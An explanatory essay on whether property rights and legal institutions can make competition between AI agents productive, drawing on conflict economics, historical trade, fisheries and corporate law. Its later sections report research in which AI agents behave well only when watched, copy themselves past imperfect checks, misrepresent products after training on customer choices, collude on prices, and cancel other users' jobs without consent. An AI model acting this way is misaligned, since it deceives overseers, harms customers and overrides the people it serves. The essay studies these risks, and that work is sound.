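# Can property rights and legal institutions make competition between AI agents productive?

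## How property, contracts and courts make trade pay better than taking

Property rights, contracts and courts let people who want different things trade instead of taking from each other. A property right is a claim that other people will help defend, to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. People don't have to be generous for this to work. A baker wants a low rent and her landlord wants a high one, but both can still profit from the lease because each knows roughly what will happen if the other cheats.

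The question is whether the same institutions can do this for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, for instance by buying, selling or negotiating. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes developers' shift toward systems that take a very general instruction, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and then make their own plans and transactions to carry it out. Such agents will often seek things that other agents hold. The rules they work under may matter as much as the goals their makers gave them in determining whether they produce and trade or spend their effort on taking things and guarding what they have.

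The question has two versions. In the first, AI agents belong to people or firms that the law can reach. If a household's shopping agent or a bank's trading agent cheats someone, the victim can sue the household or the bank. The legal institutions already exist, and the difficulty is linking an agent's conduct to someone who is legally responsible for it.

In the other version, AI systems would themselves be legal persons, as companies are, able to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in their own names. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* as a way to protect humans. They argue that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, would have less reason to fight humans if it could profit from trading with them. They compare this to ordinary commerce, where buyers and sellers are also misaligned, in the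 sense that each pursues their own interests, and contract law routinely manages the conflict.

Both versions borrow the same mechanism from human affairs, so it makes sense to get the mechanism straight before asking whether it carries over.

### What insecure property costs

Economists mostly assume that people earn a living by producing and trading, but a smaller literature also considers stealing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace this literature to Trygve Haavelmo in 1954 and largely credit its revival to Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. In the basic model, two parties divide their effort between making things and fighting over what they have made. Fighting includes defense, such as locks and guards.

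Give each party 100 units of effort. A unit of productive effort yields a unit of output, all the output goes into one pile, and each party takes a share of the pile equal to its share of the total fighting effort. If party A spends *a* on fighting and party B spends *b*, then A ends up with

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × (200 − *a* − *b*).

If neither fights, the pile is 200 and an even split gives each 100. But this peace does not last, because if B spends nothing on fighting, A can spend one unit and take the remaining 199. B expects this, so B arms too.

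How far does it go? One more unit of fighting gains A a slightly larger share of the pile, and the gain in share is *b* / (*a* + *b*)². It also shrinks the pile by one unit, of which A would have received *a* / (*a* + *b*). A keeps adding to its fighting effort until the gain and the loss are equal:

*b* × (200 − *a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)² = *a* / (*a* + *b*), which simplifies to (*a* + *b*)² = 200*b*.

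The same holds for B with *a* and *b* swapped. Since the two parties are identical, *a* equals *b* in equilibrium, so 4*a*² = 200*a* and *a* = 50. Each spends 50 on fighting, which leaves a pile of 100, and each gets 50.

The formula also shows how quickly a little mistrust grows. If B spends 1, A's best reply is to spend about 13. B's best reply to that is about 38, A's next is about 49, and then both reach 50. At that point, neither can do better by changing only its own spending. If B stays at 50, A would get about 42 by cutting back to 25 and 45 by going up to 75.

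The entire loss in this example, 100 of a possible 200 units, is output that the two parties didn't produce because they were busy fighting or preparing to fight. The example leaves out destruction, which adds to the losses in real conflicts.

Now suppose the two could have secure property, but the police, land registries and judges it requires would use up *c* units from each of them. Each then keeps 100 − *c*, which is more than 50 whenever *c* is less than 50. Even a very wasteful legal system that used up 40 percent of everybody's effort would leave both parties better off than they would be without it.

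But they cannot get there by promising each other to disarm. If each party can spend either 50 or nothing on fighting, each has 100 when both disarm and 50 when both fight. A party that fights a disarmed opponent takes the whole remaining 150 and leaves the other with nothing. Each party therefore does better by fighting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual disarmament to mutual fighting. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to disarm would need someone to enforce it, and the parties have no one who can.

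The model supports the direction of the effect and the reason for it, but the figure of 50 depends on how well fighting works, which the model represents with an exponent on fighting effort. With the exponent at one half, extra fighting gains less, so each party puts about 33 into fighting and keeps about 67. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if it takes no more than about 33 from each party. As of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate from data how fighting effort affects the outcome.

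The parties' starting resources also matter. If one party has 140 units of effort and the other has 60, and they are equally productive, both still spend 50 on fighting and end up with 50. Hirshleifer named this leveling the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose from production forgone, so it puts a larger share of its effort into fighting. Secure property would give the rich party 140 and the poor party 60, a gain of 90 for the first and 10 for the second. If enforcement takes 20 from each, the poor party would rather fight, unless the rich one covers more than three quarters of the total of 40. A party that owns little therefore has little reason of its own to support a system of property, and that will matter for any AI system that starts with nothing.

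The absence of open fighting does not prove that property is secure, either. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) found that parties without property rights can cooperate even in a single encounter, but that one may still dominate the other. He also found that the more productive party tends to have less power. Because its time is worth more in production, it arms less and receives a smaller share.

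### Why a sale needs more than two willing parties

Secure possession lets people keep what they have, but most of the gains come from trade, which moves things to whoever values them more. Trade also creates a new opportunity to cheat. Neither side can do much harm when goods and payment change hands at the same moment, but any delay means one side has to go first and could be cheated. Salib and Goldstein quantify this problem.

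A seller has goods worth 1 to her, and a buyer has money worth 1 to him. If they trade at a fair price, each ends up with 3, so the total rises from 2 to 6 although nobody has made anything new. An interaction that creates value in this way, so that all parties can end up better off, is positive-sum. But if the buyer receives the goods and keeps his money, he has 5 and the seller has nothing. The reverse is true if the seller takes the money and doesn't deliver. The table shows how a court changes these payoffs.

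| What happens | Without a court (buyer, seller) | With damages for breach (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a court, this is the prisoner's dilemma again. If the other side performs, cheating yields 5 instead of 3, and if the other side cheats, cheating yields 1 instead of 0. So both cheat or, more realistically, they never negotiate, and four units of value are lost even though no one has done anything wrong.

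With a court, the cheated party sues. The usual remedy is expectation damages, generally the agreed price, and someone also has to pay for the lawsuit. The numbers fit a buyer who has to pay 3 after all, and a seller who receives that 3 but loses 1 to legal expenses. Each party now does better by performing, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other performs and 2 rather than 1 if the other doesn't. Neither has become any kinder, but Salib and Goldstein add that the contract has reduced their misalignment in a limited way, since each now has a selfish reason to do what the other wants.

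Damages both punish the cheat and protect the party who went first. If the court instead fined the cheat 3 and gave the victim nothing, performing would still be best against a partner who performs, bringing 3 rather than 2. But against a partner who cheats, performing would bring 0 and cheating 1. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side's best move is to match the other's. Two parties who trust each other will trade in such a game, but two strangers may not, even if neither wants to cheat. Compensation removes the need for trust, which is a considerable advantage over a fine for agents that meet once and know nothing of each other.

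An imperfect court can still make cheating unprofitable. If it acts on a breach with probability *q* and otherwise does nothing, cheating a partner who performs brings 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from performing once *q* exceeds two thirds. In this example, a court that catches seven cheats in ten is therefore enough, but one that catches six in ten is not, though the two would look similar to an outside observer.

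Even without a court, a buyer and seller who expect to deal again can have reason to be honest, because a cheat gives up later profits. Suppose that after each sale there is a probability *p* of another, and that one act of cheating ends all trust between the two, so that each gets only 1 per round from then on. Honest dealing is worth 3 / (1 − *p*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*), so honesty is worth more if *p* is above one half. Many business relationships meet that condition, but in the many that do not, the threat that deters cheating has to come from someone other than the victim.

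### Merchants, ranchers and former colonies

The best-known merchants who supplied that threat themselves are the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish traders from North Africa and Sicily in the eleventh century. Scholars know of them from letters that survived in a storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Egypt who shipped pepper to Palermo saved a great deal of travel by having another trader sell it there, but he couldn't see what price it fetched. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders held their overseas agents to account through a coalition whose members told each other about misconduct and would not hire a known cheat.

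Greif explains why merchants who had lost nothing would still join in punishing a cheat. An agent with a bad name has little future business in the group left to lose, so he has more reason to cheat again, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant is therefore better off hiring someone else. This holds even if the cheat's character is no worse than other people's, provided only that everyone expects everyone else to join the boycott.

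*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) describes cases from the letters that seem to fit this pattern. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody would go into business with him. In another case, an agent sold a merchant's pepper at a low price, later sold his own for more, and shared the difference with the merchant, although the law did not require him to.

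Greif's comparison with Genoa is more systematic. Among the Maghribis, 71 percent of the traders who appear repeatedly worked both as merchants and as agents for others, compared with 21 percent in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century. His theory predicts this difference, because an agent who has his own goods in other people's hands has a reason to behave well. If he doesn't, they can keep his money. About 15 percent of the Maghribi letters' content concerns the conduct of other traders. In a main collection of 745 documents, Greif counts at most six that might record a trade dispute in court.

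Edwards and Ogilvie rejected nearly all of this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They pointed out that the traders had Jewish courts and could go on to Muslim ones, that many of their dealings were legal partnerships, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In their view, no document shows that a coalition existed. In the 2012 journal version, they allowed that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements alongside the courts. Greif has always granted that courts had a role, for example in making misconduct public and recording settlements. The historian Jessica Goldberg, who reconstructed these merchants' business world, describes them as using both gossip and legal mechanisms to manage distant agents.

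The small number of lawsuits cannot show whether the Maghribi traders relied on courts because, as Greif himself observes, there are few cases both when everyone fears a court and when everyone ignores it. Greif has better evidence in the content of their letters. The Maghribis used letters to spread news of other people's disputes, while a large archive of sixteenth-century Genoese letters seems to contain no such news. Reputation seems to have done much to enforce agreements among the Maghribis, but it seems unsafe to cite them as people who managed without law.

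Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* (1991) describes a modern case in which people could go to court but mostly didn't. Ellickson, a law professor, interviewed ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County, California, about what happens when cattle stray and do damage. Ranchers were generally liable for the damage in some parts of the county and generally not liable in others. The neighbors paid little attention to this difference and often had the law wrong. They believed that owners were responsible for their animals wherever they strayed, and they kept a rough mental account of favors and injuries. When someone refused to make up an imbalance, they gossiped about him and occasionally threatened to harm his animals.

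The Maghribis and the ranchers each dealt with people they knew, directly or through someone else, and expected to meet again. Ellickson limited his claim to close-knit groups for that reason. Software agents that any user can start, copy and delete within minutes do not form such a group by default, although someone could build records for them that served a similar purpose.

*Unbundling Institutions* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2005) provides evidence on whole economies by separating two kinds of institutions that usually go together. Contracting institutions govern dealings between ordinary citizens, such as a lender and a borrower. Property rights institutions protect citizens against expropriation, in which the government or powerful elites take property without the owner's consent and without full payment.

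They measured contracting institutions partly by the number of formal steps a creditor has to take to collect on a bounced check. According to World Bank figures they quote, enforcing a simple commercial debt cost over 440 percent of annual income per head in the Dominican Republic and took 495 days, compared with less than 12 percent and 50 days in New Zealand. Their preferred measure of property rights institutions was a score from one to seven for how tightly a country's rules constrain its executive.

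Rich countries might be able to afford better courts and more restrained governments, so a correlation between institutions and wealth would be weak evidence that the institutions created the wealth. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked among former European colonies for historical accidents that had affected one kind of institution and not the other. Britain exported the common law, and most of its rivals exported French civil law, which is more formal. Europeans also tended to settle and build institutions that restrained rulers where few of them died of disease, and to build extractive regimes where many did. In the data, legal formalism varies mainly with the origin of the law, and constraint on the executive varies mainly with settler deaths. Former British colonies average 2.8 on the index of legal formalism and those with French law 4.7, with little difference between healthy and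 deadly places. Constraint on the executive averages 5.6 in the healthier British colonies against 3.8 in the deadlier ones, and 5.0 against 3.3 among those with French law.

Acemoglu and Johnson found that protecting property from the state had a large effect on income per head, investment and credit. Once they controlled for it, contracting institutions had no visible effect on any of the three, and only some effect on the size of the stock market. Their explanation is that people can work around a bad court. A lender who expects defaults can charge more interest, ask for different terms or lend to people he knows. But people cannot use a contract to protect themselves from the government, because the government enforces contracts.

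This rests on the strong assumption that the death rates of settlers centuries ago affect incomes today only through property institutions. It is also somewhat unclear what the constraint score measures. *Further Unbundling Institutions* (Braunfels, 2016) split the categories again for former colonies and found a strong effect of political institutions that hold elites in check, some evidence for an effect of institutions that protect property, and no evidence for an effect of contracting institutions. Both studies found that courts for private contracts mattered least. That should not count against the sale example above, since reputation, collateral and a higher price for risk solve the same problem by other means. The findings do suggest that the worst danger to an owner is the party with enforcement power, meaning the practical ability to find rule-breakers and make them pay, stop or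 give things back. For AI systems that would own property, humans currently hold that power.

### Where ambition goes

In the contest model, the split between production and fighting depends on the return to each. William Baumol made the corresponding claim about real societies in a 1990 essay, *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive*. Baumol thought that every society has a fair number of enterprising individuals, although stagnation is usually blamed on a lack of them. In his view, the rules of the game determine whether they build businesses, turn to crime and war, or go in for rent-seeking, which means working to obtain a transfer, such as a monopoly or a government favor, without producing anything.

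His evidence is a series of historical sketches. Ambitious Romans sought wealth in land, moneylending and the profits of office, and left commerce largely to people of low standing. In imperial China, able men took the civil service examinations, and a successful official could use his post to enrich himself. Medieval European nobles fought each other for land. These sketches illustrate his claim but would not persuade a determined skeptic, who could say that people's ambitions shaped the rules rather than the reverse. The claim is still attractive because rules are easier to change than people.

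The rules that determine what pays may shape the behavior of AI agents even more than they shaped that of Romans. A Roman had to notice where the money was and decide to go after it. AI agents can change without anyone making that decision, through selection, in which some kinds of agent spread because they are copied, funded or kept in use more than others. Hadfield and Koh stress that market forces will shape which agents developers build and deploy, and they raise the possibility that a developer might do well by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high. The rules determine whether agents earn more for their users by dealing honestly or by cheating in ways no one detects. Users will run more of whichever kind earns more, and that kind will spread much faster than a generation of Romans could change its habits.

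### What the mechanism needs

The models and the cases come with conditions, and most of them are easy to overlook because human societies meet them without much thought.

The parties have to be identifiable. A court cannot order a nameless defendant to pay, and a boycott fails against a cheat who returns under a new name. States have long worked to make people identifiable. Hadfield and Koh mention that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames in order to tax people, and that in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land and use the courts to enforce their rights. They also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either consumer goods or copies of itself. If some machines are too prone to copying themselves and buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from the rest, those machines take over in every stable outcome of the model, and human consumption falls to zero.

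Penalties also deter only people who have something to lose. In the sale, a trader gets 5 by cheating a partner who performs and 3 by being honest, so the threat of a lawsuit works only if the court can seize more than 2 units of the trader's assets. A trader with less than that is judgment-proof, meaning too poor for liability to deter much. The fear of losing future business can deter cheating instead, as it did among the Maghribis, but only for someone who plans to keep trading.

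Property and contracts also need an enforcer strong enough to act against whoever breaks the rules and restrained enough not to take the parties' property itself. Acemoglu and Johnson's results are mostly about restraint. The enforcer's strength limits what parties can usefully promise, because a court can deal with an unpaid invoice but not with a breach that destroys the court. This is why Salib and Goldstein do not think that humans and AI systems could simply sign a treaty not to attack each other.

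Even with all of this in place, trade can benefit those who take part while harming others, unless the participants bear its costs. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Two firms that agree to fix prices both gain, as do a factory and a haulier who agree to tip waste into a river, but other people bear the costs. The table counts only the buyer's and seller's payoffs, so its numbers would be the same if the goods had been stolen from a third person or had poisoned one. Competition can make externalities worse through a race to the bottom, in which each firm gives up a safeguard to keep up with its rivals and all of them end up worse off.

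## Lawful competition that leaves people worse off

Ten factories on a river make the same product. Each runs a filter that costs 4 a year and prevents 10 of damage to people downstream, who have no right to sue. One factory removes its filter, cuts its prices and takes customers from the rest, so the rest remove theirs too. Competition passes the saving on to customers, and the factories earn what they earned before. For each filter removed, customers gain 4 and people downstream lose 10. Nobody has stolen anything, and the courts have enforced every sale. If the factories' owners drink from the river, they may all end up worse off too, yet none gains by putting a filter back alone.

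Lawful competition can leave people worse off when it causes damage that no one has to pay for (an externality), when a resource has no owner, when firms can choose which jurisdiction's rules bind them, and when buyers cannot judge quality. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains the problem of hidden quality using second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars on offer are good, worth 8 to their owners and 10 to buyers, and half are bad, worth 3 to their owners and 4 to buyers. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 7, the average, so the owners of good cars keep them, even though each sale would have created 2 units of value. Buyers realize that only bad cars remain and pay at most 4. Manufacturers face a similar problem when careful work costs more but buyers cannot see the difference, because a rival who skips it can charge less.

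Fisheries are the best-known case in which a new property right slowed competition that left people worse off. Scholars still disagree about whether competition between US states makes company law better or worse.

### Fish that nobody owns

A fish worth 10 today might be worth 13 next year if it stays in the sea to grow and breed. Someone who owned the whole fishery would leave it there. But if twenty equally good boats share the fishery, each has a one-in-twenty chance of catching the fish later, so leaving it is worth 0.65 to the crew that finds it, while catching it now is worth 10. Each crew owns its boat and whatever it lands, and can sell the catch under an enforceable contract. These rights make the race to catch fish worse because they secure the reward for getting there first.

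A limit on the total catch can protect the fish, but crews still race to take as much as they can before the fleet reaches the limit. In Alaska's halibut fishery, the season had shrunk to two or three days a year by the early 1990s, and crews went out on those days whatever the weather. In 1995, regulators gave boat owners fixed shares of the total catch, which they could use at any time in the season or sell. The season lengthened to about eight months.

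Economists call these catch shares. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compares 121 fisheries that had adopted them with about 11,000 that had not, using records from 1950 to 2003. It counts a fishery as collapsed if its annual catch was below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, about 27 percent of the fisheries without catch shares had collapsed, roughly twice the proportion among those with them. The paper estimates that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, 9 percent would have been collapsed in 2003.

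Critics objected that the catch is a poor measure of the number of fish, because it also falls when regulators tighten the limit or boats switch to another species. Governments also did not introduce catch shares at random, and a fishery with good data and a capable regulator might have done well without them. Cindy Chu's *Thirty Years Later* (2009) found that the mass of fish rose after catch shares were introduced in 12 of 20 stocks and kept falling in the other 8. Tim Essington (2010) found that catch shares in North America made fisheries steadier from year to year but did little to change their average condition. The evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish is stronger. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (2017), by Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith, compared 39 US fisheries with similar ones that lacked catch shares and found that the shares generally lengthened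 the season.

The limit on the total catch protects the fish, and a regulator has to set and enforce it. Catch shares only divide up that limit, which removes crews' reason to hurry. They can also create a new form of cheating, because a crew whose share counts only the fish it lands can gain by throwing the small ones back dead.

### Companies that choose their law

A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and its shareholders. The state collects fees in return. New Jersey led this market until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson persuaded the legislature to tighten its rules. Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's looser rules, kept them and took over the business. About two thirds of the 500 largest US companies are now incorporated in Delaware.

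William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called this a race for the bottom in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers have most of the say in where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the fees will write rules that suit managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose law let managers cheat them. Such a company would have trouble raising money, and a buyer could take it over cheaply and replace the managers. If Winter was right, states are in a race to the top, competing to write the laws that investors want.

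Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) supported Winter by finding that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian reported in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) that the premium existed only among small companies and was gone after 1996. Many states also passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder, which is a problem for Winter's view because takeovers are supposed to discipline managers. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that there was hardly a race, because most states made little effort to attract companies. Delaware does seem to respond to a threat, though. In March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had left, the state made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner.

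The dispute is unsettled, and it is almost entirely about shareholders. A share price reflects what shareholders expect to lose under a bad law, but not what employees, customers or neighbors expect to lose, unless the company would have to pay them. Competition between states could therefore improve the law for investors while making it worse for everyone else. The same concern would apply to a state that offered AI systems legal personality on easy terms, because the state would collect the fees while the people those systems cheated might live elsewhere.

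### Selection for selfish agents

Competition among people mostly changes what existing competitors do, but competition among AI agents also affects which agents exist. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, based an argument on this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He began with the three conditions that natural selection requires: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three because developers build different agents, base new ones on those that did well, and sell some more widely than others.

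Hendrycks then argued that the agents that spread will tend to be selfish. He called an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. In his example, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus some profitable illegal ones. It won't use the illegal ones often, but over time it will earn more, and other companies will copy it.

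Institutions could not easily prevent agents from varying or developers from copying the successful ones, but they can change which agents succeed. As with the imperfect court in the sale example, a large enough penalty, imposed often enough, makes cheating unprofitable, and companies then copy the law-abiding agents. This would work even if developers did not know how to give agents better motives.

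Hendrycks favors regulation, but he also argued that penalties select only against the cheats that people catch. Volkswagen sold cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted the rest of the time. An agent that similarly behaves well only when someone is watching would do better than both an honest agent and a careless cheat. As such agents spread, the chance of being caught falls, and a penalty that was once large enough to deter cheating no longer is. Courts also would not punish much of what he calls selfish behavior, such as an agent taking over a task and leaving a person jobless. He advised against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread. This objection applies directly to the kind of legal personhood that Salib and Goldstein propose.

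The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Wolves became fierce because they had to survive in the wild, but people bred some of them into dogs. Developers and customers choose AI systems deliberately, as breeders choose animals, and may well prefer docile ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Their reply is persuasive for traits that people want and can see, but people have much less control if they can't tell a docile system from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

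### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes 2024, first circulated in 2023) models a market in which buyers cannot see the trait that matters. Each firm owns one machine, buys electricity for it and sells what it makes. The machine's software determines how much of the output is new machines and how much is consumer goods, and it installs a copy of itself in every new machine. People cannot change the software, but they can switch any machine off, and they control the electricity, whose total supply is fixed.

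Suppose a machine with its usual electricity makes 3 units of output. Ideally, it makes 1 new machine to replace itself and 2 units of consumer goods. An error then creates a few variants that make 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the variants from ordinary machines, both sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The number of variants relative to ordinary machines grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. A variant that started as one machine in 10,000 would match the ordinary machines in number after about 97 rounds, and one that made 1.2 copies could then overtake it. In the only stable outcome, there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to make one copy of itself, and none makes consumer goods. A machine that did make some goods would leave less than one copy of itself, so its line would die out.

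Every machine in this economy always has an owner, and every market clears. The failure lies in how machines are priced. If buyers could read the software, they could refuse to pay anything for a machine that makes too many copies. Selling the few goods such a machine made would not cover its electricity bill, so the firm that owned it would leave it off. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome can be stable under these conditions, but it is not stable if buyers can tell the machines apart and still pay the same price for all of them.

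More surprisingly, almost perfect information doesn't help. Suppose buyers can see how many copies a machine's parent made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. Ordinary machines then show readings between 0.9 and 1.1, and any higher reading must come from a fast copier. Suppose also that buyers scrap every machine that reads above 1.1, and that errors follow a triangular distribution, becoming steadily rarer toward the limits.

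- A variant that makes 1.05 copies produces a reading above 1.1 in 12.5 percent of cases. It multiplies by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and dies out.
- A variant that makes 1.01 copies does so in only 0.5 percent of cases. It multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and spreads.

More accurate readings only make the variant that gets through smaller. The risk of exposure shrinks faster than the variant's advantage.

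The claim that any imperfection is fatal depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error changes without jumps, so that it fades to zero at the limits. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant in 5 percent of cases, it would multiply by about 0.96, and their proof would fail.

The assumption that machines install their own software matters even more. A buyer can check a program against an approved original without understanding it, as software companies routinely do, so copying errors would be easy to find. The check would not work on AI systems that train new systems instead of copying themselves, because there would be no original to compare with. The model also has no government that might notice consumer goods disappearing and order an inspection, and it does not estimate how long the process would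 take. It proves that ownership and market-clearing prices are not enough to keep production useful to people, but it is a poor guide to how likely the catastrophe is.

### Training on what customers choose

A milder version of the same problem is easy to test, because developers can train a model directly on customers' choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales version, a model read a real product's description and wrote competing pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch, and in one variant they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated this with candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and with news articles and simulated social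 media users. GPT-4o checked the results on 1,024 new items for each task.

The table shows the variant with comments. Extra wins are the percentage points by which a model's win rate against the untrained model exceeds 50 percent, the rate expected from an even match. False content means product misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Extra wins | False content before training | False content after training |
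|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist campaign language and encouragement of harmful behavior rose for both models. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not limited to simulated customers.

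The effects are smaller than the paper's abstract might suggest. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 pitches per hundred. It is also unclear whether misrepresentation caused the gain in sales. In the paper's table, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 40 percent while its sales barely changed, so the training may have made the model less accurate without giving it any advantage. That would still be bad for customers, but competition would not pressure developers to accept it, because they could fix it without losing business.

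### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Customers can also lose when sellers compete too little. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and they were told to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion to cooperate. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing firms would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. At the monopoly price, each firm sells about 37 units a period instead of 47, but its profit rises from about 22 to 34.

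The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, and how much more depended on wording in their instructions that would look harmless to most users. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. When they instead repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, prices were higher and total profits were close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the second instructions in February 2026 using GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79, about 22 percent above the competitive price.

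The agents' written plans suggest why. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more. Sentences about undercutting the competitor led it to charge less. The agents also tended to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices and then raising them gradually, which is how human cartels discourage cheating.

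Selection may not end this, even though a seller that undercuts a cautious rival gains customers. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more, but both still charged more than the competitive price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations. Where two firms competed locally, margins increased once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. Agents outside the laboratory will also often have ways to communicate. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models that had other channels of communication used them to collude.

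Bargaining agents could fail in the other direction by holding out too long. Hadfield and Koh point out that an owner often gains by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal, and that owners can adjust an AI agent's eagerness more freely than a person's. If a sale would create 6 units of value, each owner would like an agent that insists on 5 of them. If both owners choose such an agent, there is no sale. Hadfield and Koh raise this race to the bottom as a possibility and offer no evidence that it has happened.

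### One budget and many agents

Like the boats in the fishery, agents that work for different people often draw on a resource that none of them owns. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models on 77 such scenarios. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent against a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of computing tokens that was too small for all their jobs. For example, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens but had only 100 million to share. With the model Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed work worth 64 percent of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent.

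This looks like overfishing, except that many of the agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because it freed tokens for more valuable work, though the users who lost their jobs in the queue would have had reason to object.

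Other scenarios went wrong for more mundane reasons. When agents placed group orders or bookings, they often did so without reading other users' messages in their inbox. The sender had made the key request in at least 94 percent of the runs that ended in an order, but the agent that placed the order had seen the request in only 47 to 67 percent of them. When a software check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were simply run again. At a simulated clinic, agents often gave urgent patients a later appointment or other advice instead of moving a routine booking. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent.

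### What more property would fix

Some of these failures happen because nobody owns the thing at stake. If the people downstream could sue for the damage, each factory would keep its filter, which costs 4, rather than pay a bill for 10. Ronald Coase observed in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that it might not matter who held the right if bargaining cost nothing. If the factories had a right to pollute, the residents could pay each of them a little over 4 to stop. But a hundred thousand residents would find it hard to organize that payment, and each would prefer that the others paid.

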